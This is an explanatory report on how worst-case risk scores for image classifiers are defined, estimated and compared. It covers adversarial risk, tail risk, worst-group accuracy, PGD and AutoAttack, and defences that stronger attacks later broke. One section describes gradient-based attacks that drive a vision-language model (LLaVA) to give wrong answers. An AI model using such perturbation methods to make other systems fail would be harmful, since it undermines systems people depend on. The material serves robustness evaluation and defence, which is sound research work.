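# Worst-case risk scores for image classifiers: how they are defined, estimated and used

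## What a worst-case risk score measures

A worst-case risk score measures how badly an image classifier can fail, or how often it fails, on inputs that are rare or chosen by an adversary. An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following written rules, so nobody can tell from the program which images they will get wrong. Engineers have to test them, usually on a test set of images that were kept out of training and that people have labelled with the correct class. The share of test images that the classifier gets right is its average accuracy.

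Researchers have defined many worst-case risk scores, and for the same classifier they can range from 0% to above 95%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the definitions, so this report explains the definitions before presenting any evidence.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy gives every test image the same weight, so failures on a rare kind of image barely lower it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed how large this effect can be in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a classifier could misclassify all 56 and lose only 1.2 percentage points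 of average accuracy on the training images. The network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A second network, which classified celebrity portraits by hair colour (blond or dark), reached 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst combination of hair colour and gender, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Ordinary test images also contain no deliberate changes. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) conventionally trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.38% of the test images correctly, but only 1.25% after an attack, which is an algorithm that searches for a small damaging change to each image.

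To compare such failures, researchers use a loss, a number that grows with the severity of a mistake. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The cross-entropy loss depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class: it is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.1 if the probability is 90% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Average risk is the expected loss over the distribution $D$ of images $x$ and correct classes $y$:

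$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output and $\ell$ the loss. Nobody knows $D$ itself, so in practice the mean over a test set stands in for the expectation. With the zero-one loss, average accuracy is one minus average risk.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

A perturbation is a change to an image that should leave its correct class as it was. A score for perturbed images needs a limit on the size of the change, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and it needs a norm, which is a way to measure size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes both of them part of the definition of an adversarial example. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, it is a point $x+\delta$ such that

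$$\|\delta\|\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can disagree sharply about which changes are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shift every one of them by 8/255, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74. Turn a single black pixel white instead, and the Euclidean length is about 1.73, but the $\ell_\infty$ size is 1, some thirty times the budget. A faint haze over the whole picture and one glaring dot are thus equally large by the $\ell_2$ norm, while an $\ell_\infty$ budget admits the haze and excludes the dot. Neither norm is a perfect model of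 human perception, as *From Approximation to Emergence* grants, but each gives a threat model that is mathematically explicit. (A threat model is a statement of what an adversary knows, may change and wants.)

### Scores built on the perturbations of an image

Adversarial risk takes, for every image, the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause, and averages these maxima over the images:

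$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

With the zero-one loss, an image contributes 1 to the risk if it has any adversarial examples and 0 if it has none. One minus this risk is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. This standard is strict because it covers a continuum of points around each image, many of which would never arise naturally. It also doesn't measure how common adversarial examples are, so an image with one bad perturbation in a billion contributes as much as an image with one in two.

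That silence was the complaint of Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training such a network to perfection is almost certainly infeasible, and the manufacturer must still decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, so a bare "yes, an adversarial example exists" is of little use. They proposed to measure the failure probability instead. It needs an input model, the probability distribution $\mu$ from which the perturbations come; the plainest choice makes every perturbation within the budget equally likely. It also needs a function that separates failure from success. If $z_i$ is the raw score that the network computes for class $i$, and $y$ is the correct class, then

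$$s(x)=\max_{i\neq y}\big(z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big)$$

is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the right one, and the classifier fails when $s$ is zero or more. The failure probability around $x$ is the share of the input model's probability that falls on failures:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[s(x+\delta)\ge 0\big]=\int \mathbf{1}\{s(x+\delta)\ge 0\}\,\mu(\delta)\,d\delta .$$

Probabilistic robustness is one minus this probability, averaged over a test set.

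Between the average and the maximum lies tail risk, or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which Robey and colleagues took over from portfolio optimisation. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases; *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) gives 5% as the typical fraction. The formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(x)=\min_{t}\Big\{\,t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\max(0,\;\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-t)\big]\Big\}.$$

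Here $t$ is the threshold where the tail begins. The expectation averages the loss in excess of $t$ over all perturbations, and dividing by $\alpha$ turns this into an average over the tail. The formula gives the average loss at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the maximum loss as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

Tail risk is most informative when the loss measures the degree of error, not just whether an error occurred. In an example from *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025), a handwritten-digit classifier received inputs from several distributions based on images of the digit 6. It made no errors under a uniform or a normal distribution, so an error count could not distinguish the two. However, the margin in favour of the correct class, averaged over the worst 20% of cases, was larger under the uniform distribution. Under a t-distribution, which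 produces extreme values more often, this average was negative, although the central statistics looked acceptable.

Robey and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no average over the tail. It fixes a tolerance $\rho$ and counts the images whose failure probability stays within it:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{p(x_i)\le\rho\}.$$

Accuracy at a stated failure tolerance counts an input as correct if the classifier errs on at most a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations. For a loss that can take more than two values, the matching quantity is the smallest level that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations. Tail risk, the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, is never lower than that level and is much easier to compute during training.

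### Three images with one hundred perturbations each

Suppose a test set consists of three photographs, of a cat, a ship and a truck, and the classifier labels all three correctly when they are unperturbed. The input model contains 100 equally likely perturbations of each photograph. None of the cat's perturbations causes an error, one of the ship's does, and 40 of the truck's do. With the zero-one loss, the scores are as follows.

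| Score | Cat | Ship | Truck | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0% | 1% | 40% | 13.7% |
| Failure above a 5% tolerance | no | no | yes | 33.3% |
| Tail risk, worst 5% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial example exists | no | yes | yes | 66.7% |

The ship's tail risk is 20% because the classifier misclassifies one of its five worst perturbations. (In the formula, the best threshold is $t=0$, which gives 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.) The truck has more errors than its tail has perturbations, so its tail risk is 100%.

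Given the same 41 errors in 300 trials, it is correct to say that the classifier is 86.3% robust, that two images in three pass, and that one image in three is safe. These claims differ mainly because of the ship, whose single bad perturbation makes it fail under adversarial risk but barely changes the average. At a tolerance of 0.5% the ship fails too, and accuracy at that tolerance falls to 33.3%, the same as robust accuracy. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Forty of the 41 belong to the truck, but three images that each failed 13.7% of the time would give the same average, and none of them would pass the 5% tolerance.

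Scores on real test sets spread out in the same way. The conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Robey and colleagues scored 94.38% on unaltered images, 91.31% on average over random perturbations, 79.17% at a tolerance of 1%, and 1.25% under attack.

### A sliding scale from the average to the maximum

Critics of worst-case scores say that they dwell too much on the worst case, and critics of average scores say that they are not robust enough. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, thought it very likely that people want something in the middle, and they offered a dial between the two. For a number $q\ge 1$, their score for an image is the $q$-norm of the loss over the input model:

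$$\|\ell\|_{\mu,q}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

This norm has nothing to do with the norm that limits the size of a perturbation. At $q=1$ it is the average loss. Raising losses to a high power makes the largest ones dominate the sum, and as $q$ goes to infinity the score becomes the maximum. In the small example, the ship's score rises from 1% at $q=1$ to 10% at $q=2$, 63% at $q=10$ and 95% at $q=100$. (Rice and colleagues state the result for a smooth loss. It holds for the zero-one loss here only because every one of the 100 perturbations has a positive probability; in a continuum, an isolated error has probability zero and would drop out.)

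For large $q$, the score depends on perturbations that random draws seldom hit. Rice and colleagues therefore used a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps each starting from the one before, that increasingly favoured high-loss perturbations. The geometric mean of the losses along the chain estimates the norm, and lower values are better. They applied this method to CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in different ways, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03.

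| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On randomly perturbed images | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| On attacked images | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Which classifier is most robust depends on $q$. The one trained on attacked images is the worst of the three at $q=1$ and the best from $q=100$ upwards. Even at $q=1{,}000$, the conventional classifier's estimate is less than a third of its loss under attack. Either the most damaging perturbations fill a tiny part of the allowed region, or the estimator still underestimates the score at such large $q$; the table doesn't show which.

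Robey and colleagues, who had a rival proposal, objected that $q$ is hard to choose or interpret because it has no clear relation to the robustness of the resulting classifier. An engineer can say in words what a 1% tolerance means, but not what $q=100$ means. This is a convincing objection to setting safety requirements with $q$, but it does not affect the reversal in the table.

### From one image to a whole model

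The failure probability $p(x)$ is defined for a single image. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes such local scores from global ones, which describe the model over its entire input distribution. A global score is usually the mean of the local scores over images, but other ways of combining them give different numbers. In the example, the tail risk of 40% is the mean of three tails computed separately. If all 300 trials are pooled instead, the worst 5% are 15 trials, all errors, and the tail risk is 100%. The highest failure probability of any image, 40%, is also a valid score for the whole model.

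Worst-group accuracy takes a different route and needs no perturbations. Someone divides the images into groups in advance, for instance by bird and background, and the score is the lowest accuracy of any group. In terms of loss, with $P_g$ for the distribution of images in group $g$,

$$R_{\text{group}}(f)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Sagawa and colleagues derive this from a broader idea, the worst expected loss over a stated set of possible test distributions. If that set contains every mixture of the groups, the worst mixture is the worst group alone, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. Worst-group accuracy therefore guarantees a minimum accuracy however the proportions of the groups shift, provided that the kind of images within each group doesn't change and that the test set measures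 each group accurately. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups because a much wider set of distributions can lead to overly pessimistic models, trained to handle implausible distributions.

### What a score depends on

Each of these scores depends on which inputs are included, how much weight each gets, and what counts as a failure. *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), allows each of these choices to vary while the classifier stays fixed. The classifier is a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, trained conventionally on CIFAR-10.

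"Worst case" always means the worst within a stated set, and a classifier can do worse outside it. Scores therefore depend on what the set includes. Under uniform random perturbations, the probabilistic robustness of one network is 97.64% within a radius of 0.03, 76.19% within 0.08 and 47.07% within 0.12. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) notes that if the score is the distance to the nearest error for the least robust image in a set, removing that image would probably change the result. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one training method did slightly better than the paper's own on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of images inside the smallest group shifted.

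Probabilistic robustness also depends on how the random perturbations are weighted. At a radius setting of 0.1, the ResNet-18 has a probabilistic robustness of 61.65% if the perturbations follow a uniform distribution, 44.2% if they follow a Gaussian distribution and 43.24% if they follow a Laplace distribution. Adversarial risk does not depend on weights because it is a maximum, but it does not measure how often errors occur. Webb and colleagues suggest that an input model can also give more weight to errors that would do more damage, though most published scores do not account for differences in damage.

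Differing definitions of failure cause much confusion. Suppose we add to the cat, ship and truck a photograph of a dog that the classifier labels a cat, both before and after every perturbation. If a failure is a wrong class, the average failure probability is now 141 in 400, or 35.3%. If a failure is a change of answer, as in Zhao's definition of probabilistic robustness, the dog counts as perfectly robust and the average is 10.3%. If images misclassified before perturbation are excluded, the average remains 13.7%. Zhang and colleagues exclude such images from their probabilistic scores but include them in robust accuracy, so the two percentages in one row of their results refer to different sets of images. Their probabilistic score of 97.64% corresponds to about 92.6% of all test images. They also found that the code of Robey and colleagues appeared to include misclassified images in accuracy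 at a stated tolerance, so the two papers' figures under that name are not directly comparable.

### Bounds and estimates

The formulas define the true values of these scores, but nobody can try every perturbation for a large network and a realistic budget. A published figure is therefore an upper bound, a lower bound or an estimate, and readers need to know which.

For some images, it is possible to prove mathematically that no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image without a proof may still be safe. In the original three-image example, a good method certifies the cat and gives a certified accuracy of 33.3%, which equals the true robust accuracy. A weaker method may fail to certify the cat and give 0%.

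An estimate of the failure probability from random draws can be too high or too low. One hundred independent draws from the ship's perturbations miss its only error with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, and the estimate is then zero. For very rare failures, plain sampling needs so many draws that researchers use rare-event simulation methods instead.

An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the image is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, since a better search might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, an attack that finds one of the truck's 40 errors but misses the ship's only error gives an accuracy of 66.7%, when the true value is 33.3%. The corresponding estimate of adversarial risk is 33.3%, a lower bound on the true risk of 66.7%. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against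 Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks as a tractable substitute for the true adversarial risk, and warns that a model may do better against them without lowering its true risk. When Uesato and colleagues attacked several recently proposed defences with a different family of search methods, the accuracy of those defences fell to near zero.

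## Attack experiments: searching for the most damaging change to an image

An attack experiment estimates robust accuracy by trying to make the classifier misclassify each test image. Researchers usually give the attacker full knowledge of the network, including its trained weights, which is called the white-box setting. The attacker can also set every pixel value directly, which is impossible with a printed picture held up to a camera. The only restriction is the perturbation budget. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, so most attacks use the network itself to work out whether to raise or lower each one.

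### Projected gradient descent

An attack uses the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called projected gradient descent (PGD) the most popular white-box attack of the time. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works as follows:

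1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards once to get the gradient.
3. Raise every pixel value whose gradient entry is positive by a fixed step, and lower every value whose entry is negative by the same step.
4. Move any value that has left the budget, or the range of valid colours, back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
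5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, such as 100.

In symbols, with $\eta$ for the step size and $P_S$ for the projection onto the set $S$ of allowed images, each round computes

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 climbs to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if its gradient entry stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. A value of 3 whose entry stays negative stops at 0, the bottom of the scale. In practice, many entries change sign between steps because the effect of one pixel depends on all the others.

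PGD can stall long before it reaches the worst perturbation in the budget. Croce and Hein traced many such failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. If $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that the network computes from it, the gradient of that loss is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Both parts approach zero as the probability of the correct class, $p_y$, approaches 1. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's raw score is 5 higher, so the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying every raw score by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer on any image, but it increases the difference to 500 and reduces the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD stays where it started and the classifier appears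 robust.

Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 network because the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement without changing any of the classifier's answers.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein replaced both weak parts. Their attack, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 rounds, the checks come after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size has not changed. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. This lets it search widely within the budget in early rounds before refining the best candidate.

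Their new loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the lead of the correct class by another difference between raw scores:

$$\text{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and the third-largest raw scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. Multiply all the scores by 100 and it is still −0.5, so scaling no longer hides anything.

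They compared the attacks on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest left the networks with an average accuracy of 54.84% when it used the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% when it used the new loss. Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced average accuracy to 48.53%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the loss and one third from the step size.

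AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Two of them use Auto-PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack also targets nine wrong classes, but it looks for the smallest change that crosses into each of them. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image, up to 5,000 times, and keeps those that help. Because it uses no gradients, it can fool a network whose useless gradients make the other three attacks fail.

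An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly both before any attack and after every attack. In an example from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the classifier labeled 46 of 50 unaltered images correctly, or 92%. Plain PGD reduced this to 29 images, or 58%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss made the classifier mislabel 19 of the 46, which left 27 robust images, or 54%. Later attacks in the sequence can't increase that number.

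### Why accuracy under attack errs on the high side

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as the last section explained, and combining several attacks doesn't change that. Write $\delta_a(x_i)$ for the perturbation that attack $a$ returns for image $x_i$. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{a}\mathbf 1\{f(x_i+\delta_a(x_i))=y_i\}\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\}.$$

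Accuracy under attack is at least as high as true robust accuracy on the same images, because it tests only the few perturbations that the attacks returned, while true robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the budget. Each extra attack multiplies an image's score by 1 if the classifier is still correct and by 0 if it is not, so adding attacks can lower accuracy under attack or leave it unchanged.

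The inequality is guaranteed only for the images in the test. With 1,000 test images and a score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of images is about 1.6 percentage points. The inequality also requires a classifier that always gives the same output for the same image.

An attack experiment doesn't measure how far its accuracy figure is above the true worst-case accuracy. For one small CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a certified (proven) accuracy of 32.24%, so the true value is within 0.4 points of the attack result. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most classifiers on the leaderboard have no certified accuracy, so only a better attack can reveal an inflated score.

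### Defences that later attacks broke

Better attacks exposed many inflated scores between 2018 and 2020. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or misleading, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist. With new attacks, they broke six of these defences completely and one partially. If a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, they substituted a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. They handled defences that added randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

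Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations, and broke them all. The team had chosen these defences for their teaching value, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. Croce and Hein's survey from the same year comes closer to measuring that rate. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 classifiers the reduction exceeded 10%.

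Researchers now test defences with both a standard attack and adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and RobustBench applies it to every entry. RobustBench restricts entry to classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the network, because a standard attack isn't reliable on the others. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

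The two columns still differ for some entries. A classifier built on a neural differential equation had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when researchers also tested it on perturbations they had computed on the ordinary network underneath it. The accuracy of another classifier, whose layers pass on only their largest values, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when researchers ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

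### Adversarial training and the current standings

Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few defences that no attack had defeated. For every batch of training images, the method first uses PGD to search for damaging perturbations, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. In effect, it looks for the weights with the lowest adversarial risk. The search adds a lot of computation. With three PGD steps, each update takes four forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra computation as the obstacle to larger training runs, and notes that record results on CIFAR-10 had come from adding 50 million images to the training data.

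The table gives the leading results, with a conventional network and an early adversarially trained one for comparison. The CIFAR-10 figures are from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026. The ImageNet figures are from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compiled RobustBench data in July 2026. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is half that of CIFAR-10.

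| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Conventional WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 2024 (first place) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse version of a similar network, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
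| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after adversarial training. Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack figures, ranks a MeanSparse classifier first on CIFAR-10. It is second on RobustBench because Auto-PGD, using the 2018 technique of replacing the operator with a smooth approximation, lowered its score by 2.18 points. The same attack lowered another MeanSparse classifier's score by 3.14 points. The ImageNet leader uses the same operator, so its score of 62.12% is probably a little too high as well.

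The leading entries all date from 2024 or earlier. The best CIFAR-10 score rose by almost 30 points from 2018 to 2024, but the top entry still fails on more than a quarter of the test images when each colour value can change by at most about 3% of its range.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with conventional ones. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained classifiers were on average 17.88 points less accurate than the best conventional classifier and 8.52 points less accurate than a conventional network of the same design. The smaller gap is the better estimate of the effect of adversarial training, since the larger one also reflects the choice of network. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the same-design gap was 7.92 points for classifiers that had an exact conventional match. On CIFAR-100, which has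 small pictures like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, it was 13.96 points.

### Models that answer questions about images

Many current systems use a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and pass its output to a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a system of this type that is small and old by 2026 standards. Its encoder is CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. The attack is again Auto-PGD, but the loss now measures how unlikely the correct answer to a question becomes.

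The experiments used 500 random images from each of four question-answering datasets and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A single attack run targeted one correct answer per question. A stronger ensemble of attacks targeted several accepted answers in turn, then used higher numerical precision to attack again the images on which it had not yet succeeded.

| Vision encoder | Unaltered images | Single attack | Ensemble |
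|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE (CLIP with later adversarial training) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H (large-scale adversarial training, then ImageNet) | 44.6% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (large-scale adversarial training on captioned images) | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the language model also trained on attacked images | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

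FARE and AdvXL-H are level under the single attack, but AdvXL-H is seven points ahead under the ensemble. A weak attack therefore inflates some models' scores more than others, which can hide a real difference between two models.

When Malik and colleagues tried adversarial training on the system with the standard encoder, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5% and accuracy under the ensemble stayed at zero. Adding random noise to each image before it reached the standard encoder worked much better. It brought accuracy under attack close to that of the robust encoders, even when the attacker averaged over several noisy copies. However, the researchers report that the protection doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker. That caution is warranted for a defence that relies on randomness, given the experience of 2018.

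### Measuring the smallest successful change

AutoAttack returns a yes or no for each image at one budget. If a classifier fails at 8/255, the result doesn't show whether a change of 7/255 was necessary or 1/255 would have been enough. In July 2026 Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, proposed to measure the smallest successful change for each image instead. If $d(x_i)$ is the size of the smallest one that any attack has found for image $x_i$, then

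$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{d(x_i)>\epsilon\}$$

is the accuracy under attack at every budget $\epsilon$ at once. For three images with smallest known changes of 2/255, 6/255 and 11/255, the score is 66.7% at a budget of 4/255 and 33.3% at 8/255. Since an even smaller change may exist, $d(x_i)$ can only be too large, and the whole curve errs on the high side.

To find small changes, Scionis and colleagues altered Auto-PGD so that it lowers the allowed size of the change after each success and raises it after each failure. They pooled this attack with six existing ones and wrote an algorithm that builds a combination from the pool by repeatedly adding whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, improves the result most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. They chose the combinations on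 17 robust classifiers and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each.

At the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the new method was no improvement on AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 classifiers, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average while using at most about 6,700 queries. RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ figures therefore held up under a serious independent test. With $\ell_2$ budgets, the new method matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers, even with only 4,000 queries. At 12,000 queries it lowered the scores by 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet classifier the score fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, which means that nearly a quarter of the images AutoAttack had counted as robust were not.

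Scionis and colleagues also compute how close each team comes to the best result of the whole pool, and the values are mostly above 98%. This suggests that the teams are well chosen, but the whole pool may still miss adversarial examples. All its attacks use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully assess a defence with obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

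The method can also save work. Suppose an engineer has measured one classifier with 12,000 queries and a new candidate with 4,000. More queries can only lower the candidate's curve, so if it already lies below the other curve at every budget, the engineer can reject the candidate without running the remaining 8,000 queries.

### How rankings depend on the norm and the budget

The same experiments show how well a ranking under one norm holds under another. Besides the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, Scionis and colleagues used the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Attacks limited by this norm tend to make large changes to few pixels. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers under attack with 12,000 queries. Each row names the kind of perturbation used in the classifier's training.

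| Trained against | $\ell_1$, budget 12 | $\ell_2$, budget 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ perturbations | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| $\ell_2$ perturbations | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| $\ell_1$ perturbations | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| All three kinds | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

In each column, the most accurate classifier is the one trained against that kind of change. The networks in the first two rows are both ResNet-18s, so size doesn't explain why one is ten times as accurate as the other under the $\ell_1$ norm. The classifier trained against all three kinds had more even accuracy across the columns but was not the best in any of them.

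Percentages from different columns are not comparable either. Scores are higher under $\ell_2$ partly because that test is easier. A uniform shift of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image reaches the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 at about 2.3/255 per value, while the $\ell_\infty$ test allows 8/255.

Changing only the budget reorders classifiers too. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 classifiers moved by five places or more. Some movement is unavoidable, because a budget of zero ranks classifiers by ordinary accuracy, while at very large budgets every score is close to zero and tiny differences decide the order. But strong classifiers also change places with each other. At 8/255 one CIFAR-10 network scores 67.9% and another 66.7%, yet the second has the larger area under its curve and ranks first when all budgets count.

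Scionis and colleagues want to replace the fixed budget with an index based on that area. The argument for a fixed budget is that it makes classifiers comparable. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that presented the leaderboard, describes its purpose as tracking the state of the art on "a set of well-defined tasks". If developers could choose their own budgets, each could pick the one that made their classifier look best. RobustBench makes a similar point about adaptive attacks, which it values but considers too slow and too varied to serve as a standard. A score at 8/255 also doesn't depend on which other classifiers are in the pool. The area index does, because it divides each classifier's area by that of an imaginary classifier that matches the pool's best result on every image, so adding a strong classifier lowers the index of all the others.

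This is a good reply for research, because comparing training methods requires a common test and 8/255 serves as well as any other number. (Several leaderboard entries use 0.031, or 7.9/255, which makes little difference.) It is a weaker reply for someone choosing a classifier for use, because nothing about a particular application makes 8/255 the right limit. Scionis and colleagues advise such a person to look at the part of the curve that matters for the application. This advice applies to their own index too, since an average over all budgets can hide a weakness at the small ones.

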